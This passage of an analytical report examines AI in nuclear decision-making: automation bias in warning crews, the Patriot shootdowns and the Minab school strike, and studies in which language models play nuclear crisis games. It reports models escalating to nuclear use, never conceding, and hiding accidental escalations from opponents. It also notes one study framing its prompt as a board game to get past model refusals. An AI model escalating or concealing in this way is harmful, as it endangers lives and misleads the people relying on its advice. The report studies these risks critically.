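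Kahn and colleagues' design could test whether people acted on wrong advice, but not whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, for example because a filter has discarded a real missile track.

None of these subjects is much like a president, who would be older, probably unpractised, surrounded by advisers and responsible for millions of lives. The Israeli personnel come closest because they had to approve the use of force. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports another set of survey experiments, in which choices about nuclear weapons depended heavily on context and individual temperament. An average from hundreds of participants is therefore a poor guide to how one president would act. The experiments are better evidence about warning crews, and they suggest that automation bias occurs in such crews but is not inevitable.

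### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. People also contributed, because the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

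Scharre used the case to argue that a human in the loop may control very little. He said the operators were nominally in charge but did not understand their highly automated system, which was operating in conditions that were new to it. A nuclear warning crew could be in the same position on the first day of a war.

The shootdowns are only partly an example of automation bias. Operators who trust the machine because that is standing practice are obeying the organisation, and more self-discipline on their part would not remove the practice. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza. Early press accounts described operators approving its targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these accounts were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen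 to accept.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi, though other counts differ slightly. The Pentagon has not formally accepted blame. Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to withhold their findings until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Newsweek reported in late November that the findings were still unpublished.

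There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the investigation said officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and that the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Iranian base. The Washington Post confirmed American responsibility through its own sources, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction in the same newspaper, also attributes the attack to at least one American missile.

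American forces used AI in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining data and supporting decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Their statements do not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that an officer approved it because of an AI recommendation.

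Press accounts of the cause depend largely on unnamed sources:

- The Los Angeles Times reported that years earlier an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site, but that investigators found the analyst's note had been missed and that military systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
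- Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises that report under a headline that mentions only the last of these.
- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* put the fault on people.

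Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Most of these accounts agree that the information was old, and old information would have misled a human planner too. Semafor notes that reviewers who had only the outdated data would have had little reason to doubt the target. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but someone had to compare them with the old ones. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about trusting AI assessments without verifying the intelligence they rely on. The warning is sound, but the public evidence does not yet show that trust in AI caused this mistake.

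AI may still have contributed by reducing the time and staff available for checks. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had required more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff has fewer chances to notice that a photograph is old. But software can compare photographs quickly, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence.

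The case shows that in nuclear warning, a human reviewer adds little protection if they see the same faulty data as everyone else. The 1979 training tape would have misled such a reviewer in the same way. To be useful, a reviewer needs a separate source of information and the authority to say no.

### Training and displayed confidence

The West Point results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, since cadets study military technology and learn to work with AI. They do not prove it, because the cadets were also better at the task and may have differed from the civilians in other ways before they enrolled. Cadets were less inclined than civilians to think AI more accurate than people, but this scepticism does not seem to have come from unfamiliarity, since they knew more about AI and were more enthusiastic about its benefits.

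If reliance on AI peaks among people who know a little about it, as the nine-country study suggests, an hour's briefing might make a new president trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it. Warning crews can practise often enough to get past that stage, but presidents rarely practise at all. It would be more realistic to train the president's advisers and have them explain the system's known weaknesses.

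Some evidence also supports displaying the system's uncertainty. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference. It is sensible to rely more on a tested adviser, but the label can then sway people even when the advice is wrong. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so "extensively tested" advisers gave wrong answers as often as the others. A misleading confidence score could likewise lead staff in a warning centre to trust wrong advice.

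The screen also has to show officers how likely it is that the current alarm is real. When attacks are rare, that chance can be tiny even if the program detects almost all of them.

### Judging before the machine answers

A simple remedy for over-reliance is for officers to record their own assessment before they see the program's. Stein blames the usual order, in which reviewers see the AI's output first, because those who routinely work this way gradually stop forming independent judgments and find it hard to notice that they have. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs make people verify an answer for themselves.

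In both aircraft experiments, every participant committed to an answer before receiving advice, so the low rates of bias were measured with this remedy already in place. Bias might be considerably worse in a warning centre that showed the program's verdict first. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A warning operator's first report is due so quickly that there is little time for two assessments, one after the other. Two officers could work at the same time, one with the program's assessment and one with only the sensor data, and then compare their conclusions. This would require more staff rather than more time. Commanders could also insert deliberate errors in exercises and count how many the officers caught, which would show whether checking had declined as the software improved.

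### Explanations and causes

An audience member asked Scharre whether explainable AI would change his mind. He distinguished two things often called explainable AI. One is a system that engineers can inspect to find which parts of a neural network produced an answer. The other is a system that gives reasons for its own answers, as language models already do. Those reasons are more output from the same program, and they can be wrong, just as people can be wrong when they explain themselves.

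He thought the first kind would be a "gamechanger" but was a long way off. He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude, which he said had developed a strong sympathy for animal rights that its designers had not planned, could not fully explain and could not easily adjust without side effects. An AI system used in nuclear command might develop a similar unplanned leaning about an adversary's intentions.

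Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the input. If a program gives acceleration as its reason for classifying a track as a missile, they can remove the acceleration from the recording and run the program again. If the score stays the same, the explanation was wrong. This test works well for a classifier with a few dozen measured features, but it is much harder for a language model that has summarised hundreds of intelligence reports. Nobody could do it during an attack.

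Explanations have mixed effects on users. In the Israeli experiments, explainable features reduced distrust and led users to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

The Patriot missile system also shows that an explanation has to be quick enough to use as well as true. Investigators could reconstruct the system's errors afterwards, but that did not help operators who did not understand it when they had to act.

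Some tools may need less explanation if engineers can prove how they will behave. In a chapter of Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025), robotics researcher Andrew Fishberg argues that good average performance is not enough for nuclear command and that leaders need guarantees about the worst case. He reports that such proofs are becoming possible for certain kinds of AI under standard operating conditions. Like tests, they would be better suited to calculating flight paths than to judging what a launch means.

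### Who answers for the machine's contribution

When asked at the debate who would be accountable if AI failed, Mineiro said a human would be, because AI would only support a decision made by an "empowered individual". She called this answer glib but correct. The moderator, Heather Williams, asked whether one would always know who that person was, and Mineiro said that the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons is always clear. But when Williams asked about the information behind the order, Mineiro conceded that one would not always know who was responsible for it.

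The president is responsible for the order, but the people who chose the training data, set the alarm threshold or approved a summary that left out a doubt can also be responsible. Holding only the president accountable leaves those people unidentified, gives them little reason to be careful, and makes it harder to find and correct a fault after a false alarm.

In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular conventional airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If such strikes help shape what leaders believe about a war, those leaders could make nuclear decisions without knowing whether AI played a part in the events that informed them. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments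 behind nuclear options, since a real crisis may leave no time to ask.

Annett and Giordano propose decision logs that auditors can examine and points at which a person must review the system before a crisis escalates further. A useful log would record the program's version, the data it received, what it displayed and who accepted or overruled it. This would make most inputs traceable, and the Pentagon could then name an officer to answer for each tool before anyone relied on it. The log could not show how far a recommendation had influenced someone's thinking.

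## Using AI to war-game nuclear crises

There is more public evidence about war gaming than about the other peacetime uses in Mineiro's third premise, because researchers outside government can test language models in simulated crises without secret data.

### What a war game is for

A war game places players in an invented conflict, gives them incomplete information and makes them deal with the results of their choices. Some games are used to train officers, and others to study questions such as how a crisis over Taiwan might unfold. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a war-gaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, explain that a game mainly produces evidence about human judgment. They care less about what players decide than about why, so they consider the discussion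 afterwards essential. It might show that a team ignored one source of intelligence, or that working as a group made its members more aggressive.

War games with human players take a lot of work to design, and organisers often play them only once or twice. A language model could play the adversary whenever a planner needed it and replay the same crisis many times. Officers traditionally test about three plans for a commander. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) describes a platform at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that is meant to test thousands of variations on a desktop computer.

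Playing large numbers of games also lets planners search for routes to nuclear war that they have missed. A planner could vary the opening move, the leaders' aims and the available weapons, let models play both sides, and read the games that ended in nuclear use. By the rule of three, a sequence that occurs in 1 game in 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 games, which is more than any human staff could play.

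### Peters's forecast of Chinese responses

Robert Peters proposes a model to help American planners in a major war with China, who might want to hit important targets with conventional weapons but would worry about provoking a nuclear response. The model would combine profiles of individual Chinese leaders with assumptions about China's aims, the position of both sides' forces and how much each side believes is at stake. It would then estimate how likely each Chinese response is, rather than just list the possibilities.

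In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might then give these chances:

| Chinese response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large-scale conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Destruction of the American base in Guam with a nuclear weapon | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters made up these numbers to show what a forecast could look like. In his second example, China has used a nuclear weapon first. The president orders a nuclear reply that will not widen the war, and the commander uses the model to estimate which of several strike options is most likely to end the fighting and which is most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response.

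The case for using AI to predict an adversary's reactions is stronger than its critics usually allow. Commanders have to make these predictions with or without software. A model's assumptions about Chinese aims could be written down, challenged and changed to see how the forecast moved, whereas a commander's assumptions may be hidden from everyone else. Peters would also leave the choice of targets and actions to people. He says that if AI predicts an adversary's responses better than people do, it is "irresponsible not to use" it, but it is difficult to find out whether it does.

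### What would make the percentages meaningful

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict. About one in ten events given a 10 percent chance should occur. A single outcome proves very little. If China did not respond with nuclear weapons to the attack on Hainan, that would be consistent with a risk of 2 percent, 10 percent or even 40 percent.

Telling a 2 percent risk from a 10 percent risk takes about 50 comparable crises. In 50 crises, a 10 percent risk would produce about five nuclear strikes and a 2 percent risk about one. An analyst who took three or more strikes as a sign of the higher risk would be wrong about 11 percent of the time if the true risk was 10 percent, and about 8 percent of the time if it was 2 percent. With only 20 crises, the expected numbers of strikes would be two and fewer than one, and chance could easily reverse that order.

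The United States has never bombed a Chinese naval base, so there are no closely comparable crises. Analysts could pool different kinds of crisis, which might help them test the 68 percent and 20 percent figures, since history contains many conventional reprisals and many failures to respond. Pooling would not help with the other two figures, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945, and a program that always put the chance at zero would have been right every time.

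Testing a language model on past crises is also a problem because its training data usually includes how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably make it respond as if it didn't know. It also cites work in which models changed their forecasts too little and too inconsistently when new evidence arrived, which would be a serious weakness in a fast-moving crisis.

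Testing models on events that have not yet happened avoids the problem of hindsight. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which newer models came closer to the best human forecasters but did not match them. Models have improved since then and may now match or beat those forecasters on ordinary political questions. That would be a good reason to consult a model about sanctions or elections, but only weak evidence that its nuclear forecasts are accurate.

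Running a simulation more times does not show how real leaders would act. If planners ran the Hainan scenario 10,000 times and China used a nuclear weapon against Guam in 1,000 of the games, they would know that the model makes that choice 10 percent of the time, to within about 0.6 of a percentage point. They would still not know how often Chinese leaders would make it.

### Early experiments with models as players

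Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2024. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, five commercial language models played simulated 14-day crises. Each game had eight nations, each with its own history, and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis at all. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. Every model escalated early in the game, and Rivera's team found no pattern that predicted when. Peaceful actions were more common than escalating ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

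Max Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison the same year. They gave language models and national security experts a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Skyresearch's blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, which criticizes later work, gives the number of experts as 214. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and the models responded differently when the researchers changed details of the scenario.

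People escalate in crisis games too, so an experiment that tests only models cannot show that they escalate more than people do. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six newer models with human players in crisis simulations. Both chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first, but the increase was smaller among people. In political decisions, most models, like the human players, preferred diplomacy and coordination.

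### Payne's 21 simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the best-known experiment in February 2026 in the paper *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games, 329 turns and about 780,000 words of written reasoning.

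The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army and a leader who took more risks. The players chose among 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number for his analysis but showed the models only descriptions in words.

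Each turn had three phases. Each model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next action, and finally chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's move before choosing its own.

Payne also added accidents to the games. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which included threats, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that model learned that the escalation was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have told their opponents that the escalation was unintended, but none did.

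Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its contests with other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Even so, a model that seemed cautious in slow exercises might behave differently in a game that simulated the half hour after a missile launch.

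Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models chose was to return their forces to where they had started, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Models that were losing did sometimes reduce the violence.

Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game's rules explain part of it. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough territorial lead won the game outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory. One scenario also told players that whoever struck first would probably survive. A real leader might give up land to save millions of lives, but a player had little to gain by doing so. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis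 that highly abstract, computer-assisted games encourage nuclear use because they hide the moral consequences of war, and Payne's game fits that description.

The models' forecasts are the results most relevant to Peters's idea. Claude's predictions were close to the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. But they could be badly wrong near a deadline. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue with conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. A forecasting tool that is accurate on average could fail in the same way, since an enemy's nuclear attack would probably break with its earlier behaviour.

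### What the 95 percent counts

News reports of Payne's study concentrated on one figure, 95 percent, which his paper gives for two different results. In 95 percent of the games, or 20 of 21, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert or moving weapons forward. In 95 percent, at least one side also reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, which is the result most people quote.

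The category covers a tactical nuclear strike on a military target and everything above it on Payne's scale. Two of those higher steps are only threats of a strategic attack. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat although no one had crossed the tactical threshold, so the number of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower than 20.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring in three games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident raised it to the maximum. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accidents could only make actions more severe, and that Payne's totals include their effects. It also points out that actions at or above the tactical level made up at most 11 percent of any model's choices.

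The press did not always distinguish between these meanings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne on tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons "were used" in 95 percent of the games, which is close to Payne's wording. AI Frontiers wrote that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is wrong because the figure is a share of games, not decisions.

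The difference is large because each game offered many chances to use a weapon. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 9 percent chance of being nuclear, 95 percent of games would include at least one nuclear choice. The choices in the actual games affected one another, so this calculation is only an illustration.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

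*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI, measures individual answers instead of whole games. Its 151 scenarios put real countries in the role of decision-maker and cover escalation, arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop that spread. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of each scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

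In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in between 8 percent of answers (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 percent (GLM-4.7, also a Chinese model), and nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

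These results are closer to Payne's than they appear. A model that chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time would do so at least once in about 47 percent of games with 31 independent choices. The rest of the difference could easily come from Payne's rules, which rewarded force, and from the effect of one side's escalation on the other's next move.

The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and the share ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked the same question twice could therefore get two different recommendations. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

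Variation between runs is useful when AI plays the adversary, because planners can't explore a crisis with an opponent that always makes the same move. It is a fault in an AI adviser, which should give the same answer to the same question. Even in a simulated adversary, variation misleads planners if they treat it as a measure of the real adversary's uncertainty.

The share of nuclear answers also depended on which country the models advised. Averaged across models, it was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, because states have different nuclear policies. In a sample of responses that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those written for China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the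 models portray any country accurately.

Jensen and colleagues also warn that single questions with fixed options are unlike how anyone would use a model in practice. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an original option, often combining two of them or adding a condition.

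### Asking in Japanese

Changing only the language of a question can change a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise the only country with nuclear weapons in the final round of an imaginary contest for resources. A launch would destroy the opponent, guarantee victory and bring no retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

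When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When its side was already winning easily, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent and 13 percent. The language made little difference to Sonnet when a launch was the only way to win, and five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

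The language the model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a follow-up test, Touchent gave Sonnet the English prompt for the situation in which it was already winning. Without an instruction about which language to reason in, it launched in 40 percent of runs. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while the rate was 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, the model often wrote about moral costs and millions of deaths, which the prompt had not mentioned.

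The scenario is artificial, because real nuclear powers would have to fear retaliation from one another. Touchent also presented it as a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. But the result matters for Peters's model of Chinese leaders, because its designers would have to decide whether the simulated leaders should reason in Chinese, a language Touchent did not test. If the forecast changed with the language, they would need outside evidence to decide which version to believe.

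GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the set-up.

| Study | Situation | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, real countries | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game with no deadline | Tactical level or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Tactical level or higher in 100% of games |
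| Touchent, in English | Last round, no possible retaliation | Launch in 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They do show that calling GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive makes little sense without describing the game.

Developers have released stronger models since these studies. The new models may forecast better and answer more consistently, but the tests would have to be repeated to find out, because versions from the same company can differ. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and planners would have to test that whole system. There are too few real outcomes to check Peters's percentages, and the same would be true of a stronger model's forecasts.

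### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie suspect that the models' training data is partly responsible. Classic works on nuclear strategy deal at length with threats, commitment and resolve, and much less with ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements would learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

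This explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not account for the differences between models probably trained on many of the same books. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which deadline pressure could overcome. He cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training methods.

If Panda and Reddie are right, the bias is a particular problem for forecasting. A model of Chinese decisions would rely on what China has chosen to publish, and some of that is meant to influence American planners. The forecast could then pass China's signals to the Pentagon as if they were independent evidence.

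### Whether anyone can validate a war game

Critics conclude from these experiments that language models are too erratic for nuclear war games and that nobody can validate the results. Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that treating games between models as war games is a category error, since such games provide data on language models and not on the people who would fight a war. Running more games would only add more data on the models.

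Defenders can reply that a war game is meant to explore possibilities and does not have to predict anything. If a simulated crisis reveals that a strike on a radar could blind China's nuclear warning system, planners can check the geography and equipment themselves. The finding is useful even if the model that produced it behaves nothing like a Chinese leader.

They can also point out that nobody has validated human games against a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that specialists still disagree about how to run analytical games, and that human players, too, seem to overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. An American officer playing the Chinese leader may also decide differently from a real one. Still, human players know what it is to fear death, obey a superior or protect a career, and organisers can question them about their reasons. A model can give reasons too, but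 they may not be what produced its choice.

Researchers can partly test both kinds of game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, compares its models' actions with a database of how states behaved in real crises between 1945 and 2015. Such a comparison could expose a model that never makes concessions when real governments often do. It cannot show whether a model behaves realistically after the first nuclear explosion, because the database contains no such case.

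A third defence is that these experiments put AI in a role it would not have. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never hand nuclear decisions to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) agrees that nobody is giving the nuclear codes to a chatbot, but argues that how the models behave matters because models are beginning to support human strategists.

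This defence works well for an assistant that summarises reports, but less well for Peters's proposal, in which the software has to predict what an enemy leader would do. Payne's models did something similar in every forecasting phase, and they made their worst mistakes at the most dangerous moments.

The comparison with human games does not justify the percentages either. If nobody can validate either kind of game, neither can support a claim that the risk is 10 percent rather than 2 percent. Organisers of human games can usually avoid this problem because two or three games are too few to produce anything that looks like a probability, whereas 10,000 games played by a model produce such a figure automatically.

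### Uses that do not depend on a forecast

Under either reading, AI is suited only to tasks whose results people can judge without trusting the model to predict an enemy. Panda and Reddie recommend using language models before a game to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players might ask, and look for contradictions. They also recommend using them afterwards to search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when a player's actions did not match the stated reasons. Mistakes in this work would waste time or spoil an exercise, but organisers could find most of them by reading the material.

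A model could also suggest moves that the red team, the players who represent the adversary, had not considered. Erratic behaviour may even help here, because the players can easily reject a strange suggestion. It may also help in the search through thousands of games, provided that specialists treat the results as a list of possible paths to examine and ignore how often each path occurred.

Peters's model could still be used in this reduced form. A commander could learn from it that China might answer the attack on Hainan with a nuclear strike on Guam, which steps might lead to that strike and which assumptions those steps depend on. The commander's staff could then look for evidence about those assumptions. The model still could not rank nuclear options by their chance of ending a war, because such a ranking is a forecast.

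Even a list without percentages can mislead by leaving things out. Payne's models never conceded anything, so thousands of games between them could show many ways into a nuclear war but very few ways to stop one. Organisers would need human players, or models with different instructions, to explore what happens when an adversary looks for a way to back down.

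## Planning nuclear forces and keeping them ready

Mineiro's third premise also covers force planning and readiness. In these areas, people can often check a program's answer without predicting an enemy leader's behaviour. If software predicts that a pump is about to fail, a mechanic can remove the pump and inspect it.

### Force planning as an optimisation problem

Force planners choose how many missiles, submarines and bombers to have, how many of each to keep ready and what tasks to give them. Budgets, treaties, crews and the supply of parts limit their choices. Within those limits, planners try to maximise an agreed measure, such as the number of weapons that would survive an attack. An optimisation program searches the possible combinations for the one that scores highest on that measure.

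The Air Force faces a problem of this kind because it has to replace Minuteman III, the ICBM now in American silos, with a new missile called Sentinel while keeping enough missiles on alert. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, Air Force Global Strike Command began building models of the transition in 2021. One of them, the "alert availability" model, weighs the delivery of new missiles against the number that must stay ready. A much simpler version shows how such a model works:

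r = (S − A − B) / t

Here r is the number of silos the Air Force can convert each year, S is the total number of silos, A is the number of missiles that must stay on alert, B is the number of silos under repair and t is the number of years it takes to convert one silo. The United States has 450 silos and keeps missiles in 400 of them.

| Case | Silos converted a year | Years to convert all 450 |
|---|---|---|
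| 400 missiles on alert, 10 silos under repair, two years per silo | 20 | 22.5 |
| The same, but better maintenance leaves only 5 silos under repair | 22.5 | 20 |
| The same as the first case, but with 350 missiles on alert | 45 | 10 |

The figures for repairs and conversion time are invented, and the calculation is based on Sentinel using the existing silos, a plan the Air Force was reconsidering in 2025. On these figures, better maintenance saves two and a half years, while lowering the alert requirement saves twelve and a half. Software can help with maintenance, but the alert requirement comes from a judgment about how many missiles it takes to deter an attack, which can't be worked out from maintenance records.

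A plan for the whole nuclear force depends on many judgments, including how well submarines will stay hidden, how an enemy would attack and how much damage would deter it. Different estimates can lead to a very different "best" force. Proponents can reply that fast software lets planners repeat the calculation with hundreds of sets of assumptions and look for a force that does reasonably well under most of them. This is a real advantage, although ordinary optimisation software can provide much of it without machine learning.

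### Drafting plans faster

American commands already use AI for some planning. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reports a joint interview with Adm. Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, and Gen. Randall Reed, the commander of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment for other commands. They said their staffs increasingly used AI and machine learning to plan routes and manage assets. AI helps Reed's command predict when weather or rough seas will slow a shipment or force it onto another route. Reed said AI also let his command give Correll options sooner, so Correll could develop his plans faster.

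The headline is broader than these examples. Reed and Correll described logistics, and the report does not show that AI drafts plans for nuclear strikes. Correll said that STRATCOM would be very deliberate about which technology it used for nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop. The report gives no figure for the time saved.

Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit programme, is meant to help write the plans themselves. The Pentagon wants software that can summarise large amounts of information, draft operations plans and orders, and war-game courses of action to compare their risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The American commands for the Pacific and Europe now use Thunderforge, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item.

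The summary also mentions an independent test in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. It does not name the organisation that ran the test or give the number of teams. Scale AI's sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the same percentage to "strategic and operational planning time". That is a much larger claim, because mission analysis is only the early step in which staff work out what an order requires. If it takes a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36 percent would shorten the whole process by 9 percent.

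Other evidence is thin or mixed. ExecutiveGov's *US Space Command Applies AI Tools to Operational Planning at APEX Summit* describes a trial in which four teams each used three AI tools to help write a campaign order, but no team worked by hand for comparison. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that early results in the military services have in some cases fallen short of the hype.

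Even a modest time saving could be useful. Two advocates of military AI wrote in a report covered by The Washington Times (2026) that staffs need two years to produce an operational plan, and that events have often overtaken it before it goes to print. An old nuclear plan might assign weapons to a base that an enemy has closed, or rely on aircraft that are no longer available. Faster drafting would let planners correct such mistakes more often, but lawyers and senior planners would still have to review each revision, so they would have more to read.

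### How predictive maintenance works

Mechanics can wait for a part to break, replace it on a fixed schedule or use data to estimate when it will fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) uses tyres as an example. A tyre that fails at speed may damage the suspension, but replacing every tyre after 30,000 miles may waste good ones. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with records of earlier failures to find a better time to replace each part.

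A readiness model applies this method to a whole fleet. It uses maintenance records, the age of each part and sensor data to estimate which parts are likely to fail and how many missiles or aircraft will be available in the coming months. Planners can then send crews and spare parts where they will prevent the most downtime.

A program that predicts part failures should flag enough parts to catch failures without making crews replace too many sound ones. Suppose 8 of 400 missiles have a part that will fail within six months. An unexpected failure takes a missile off alert for ten days, compared with one day for a planned replacement. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical program with replacing parts only after they fail.

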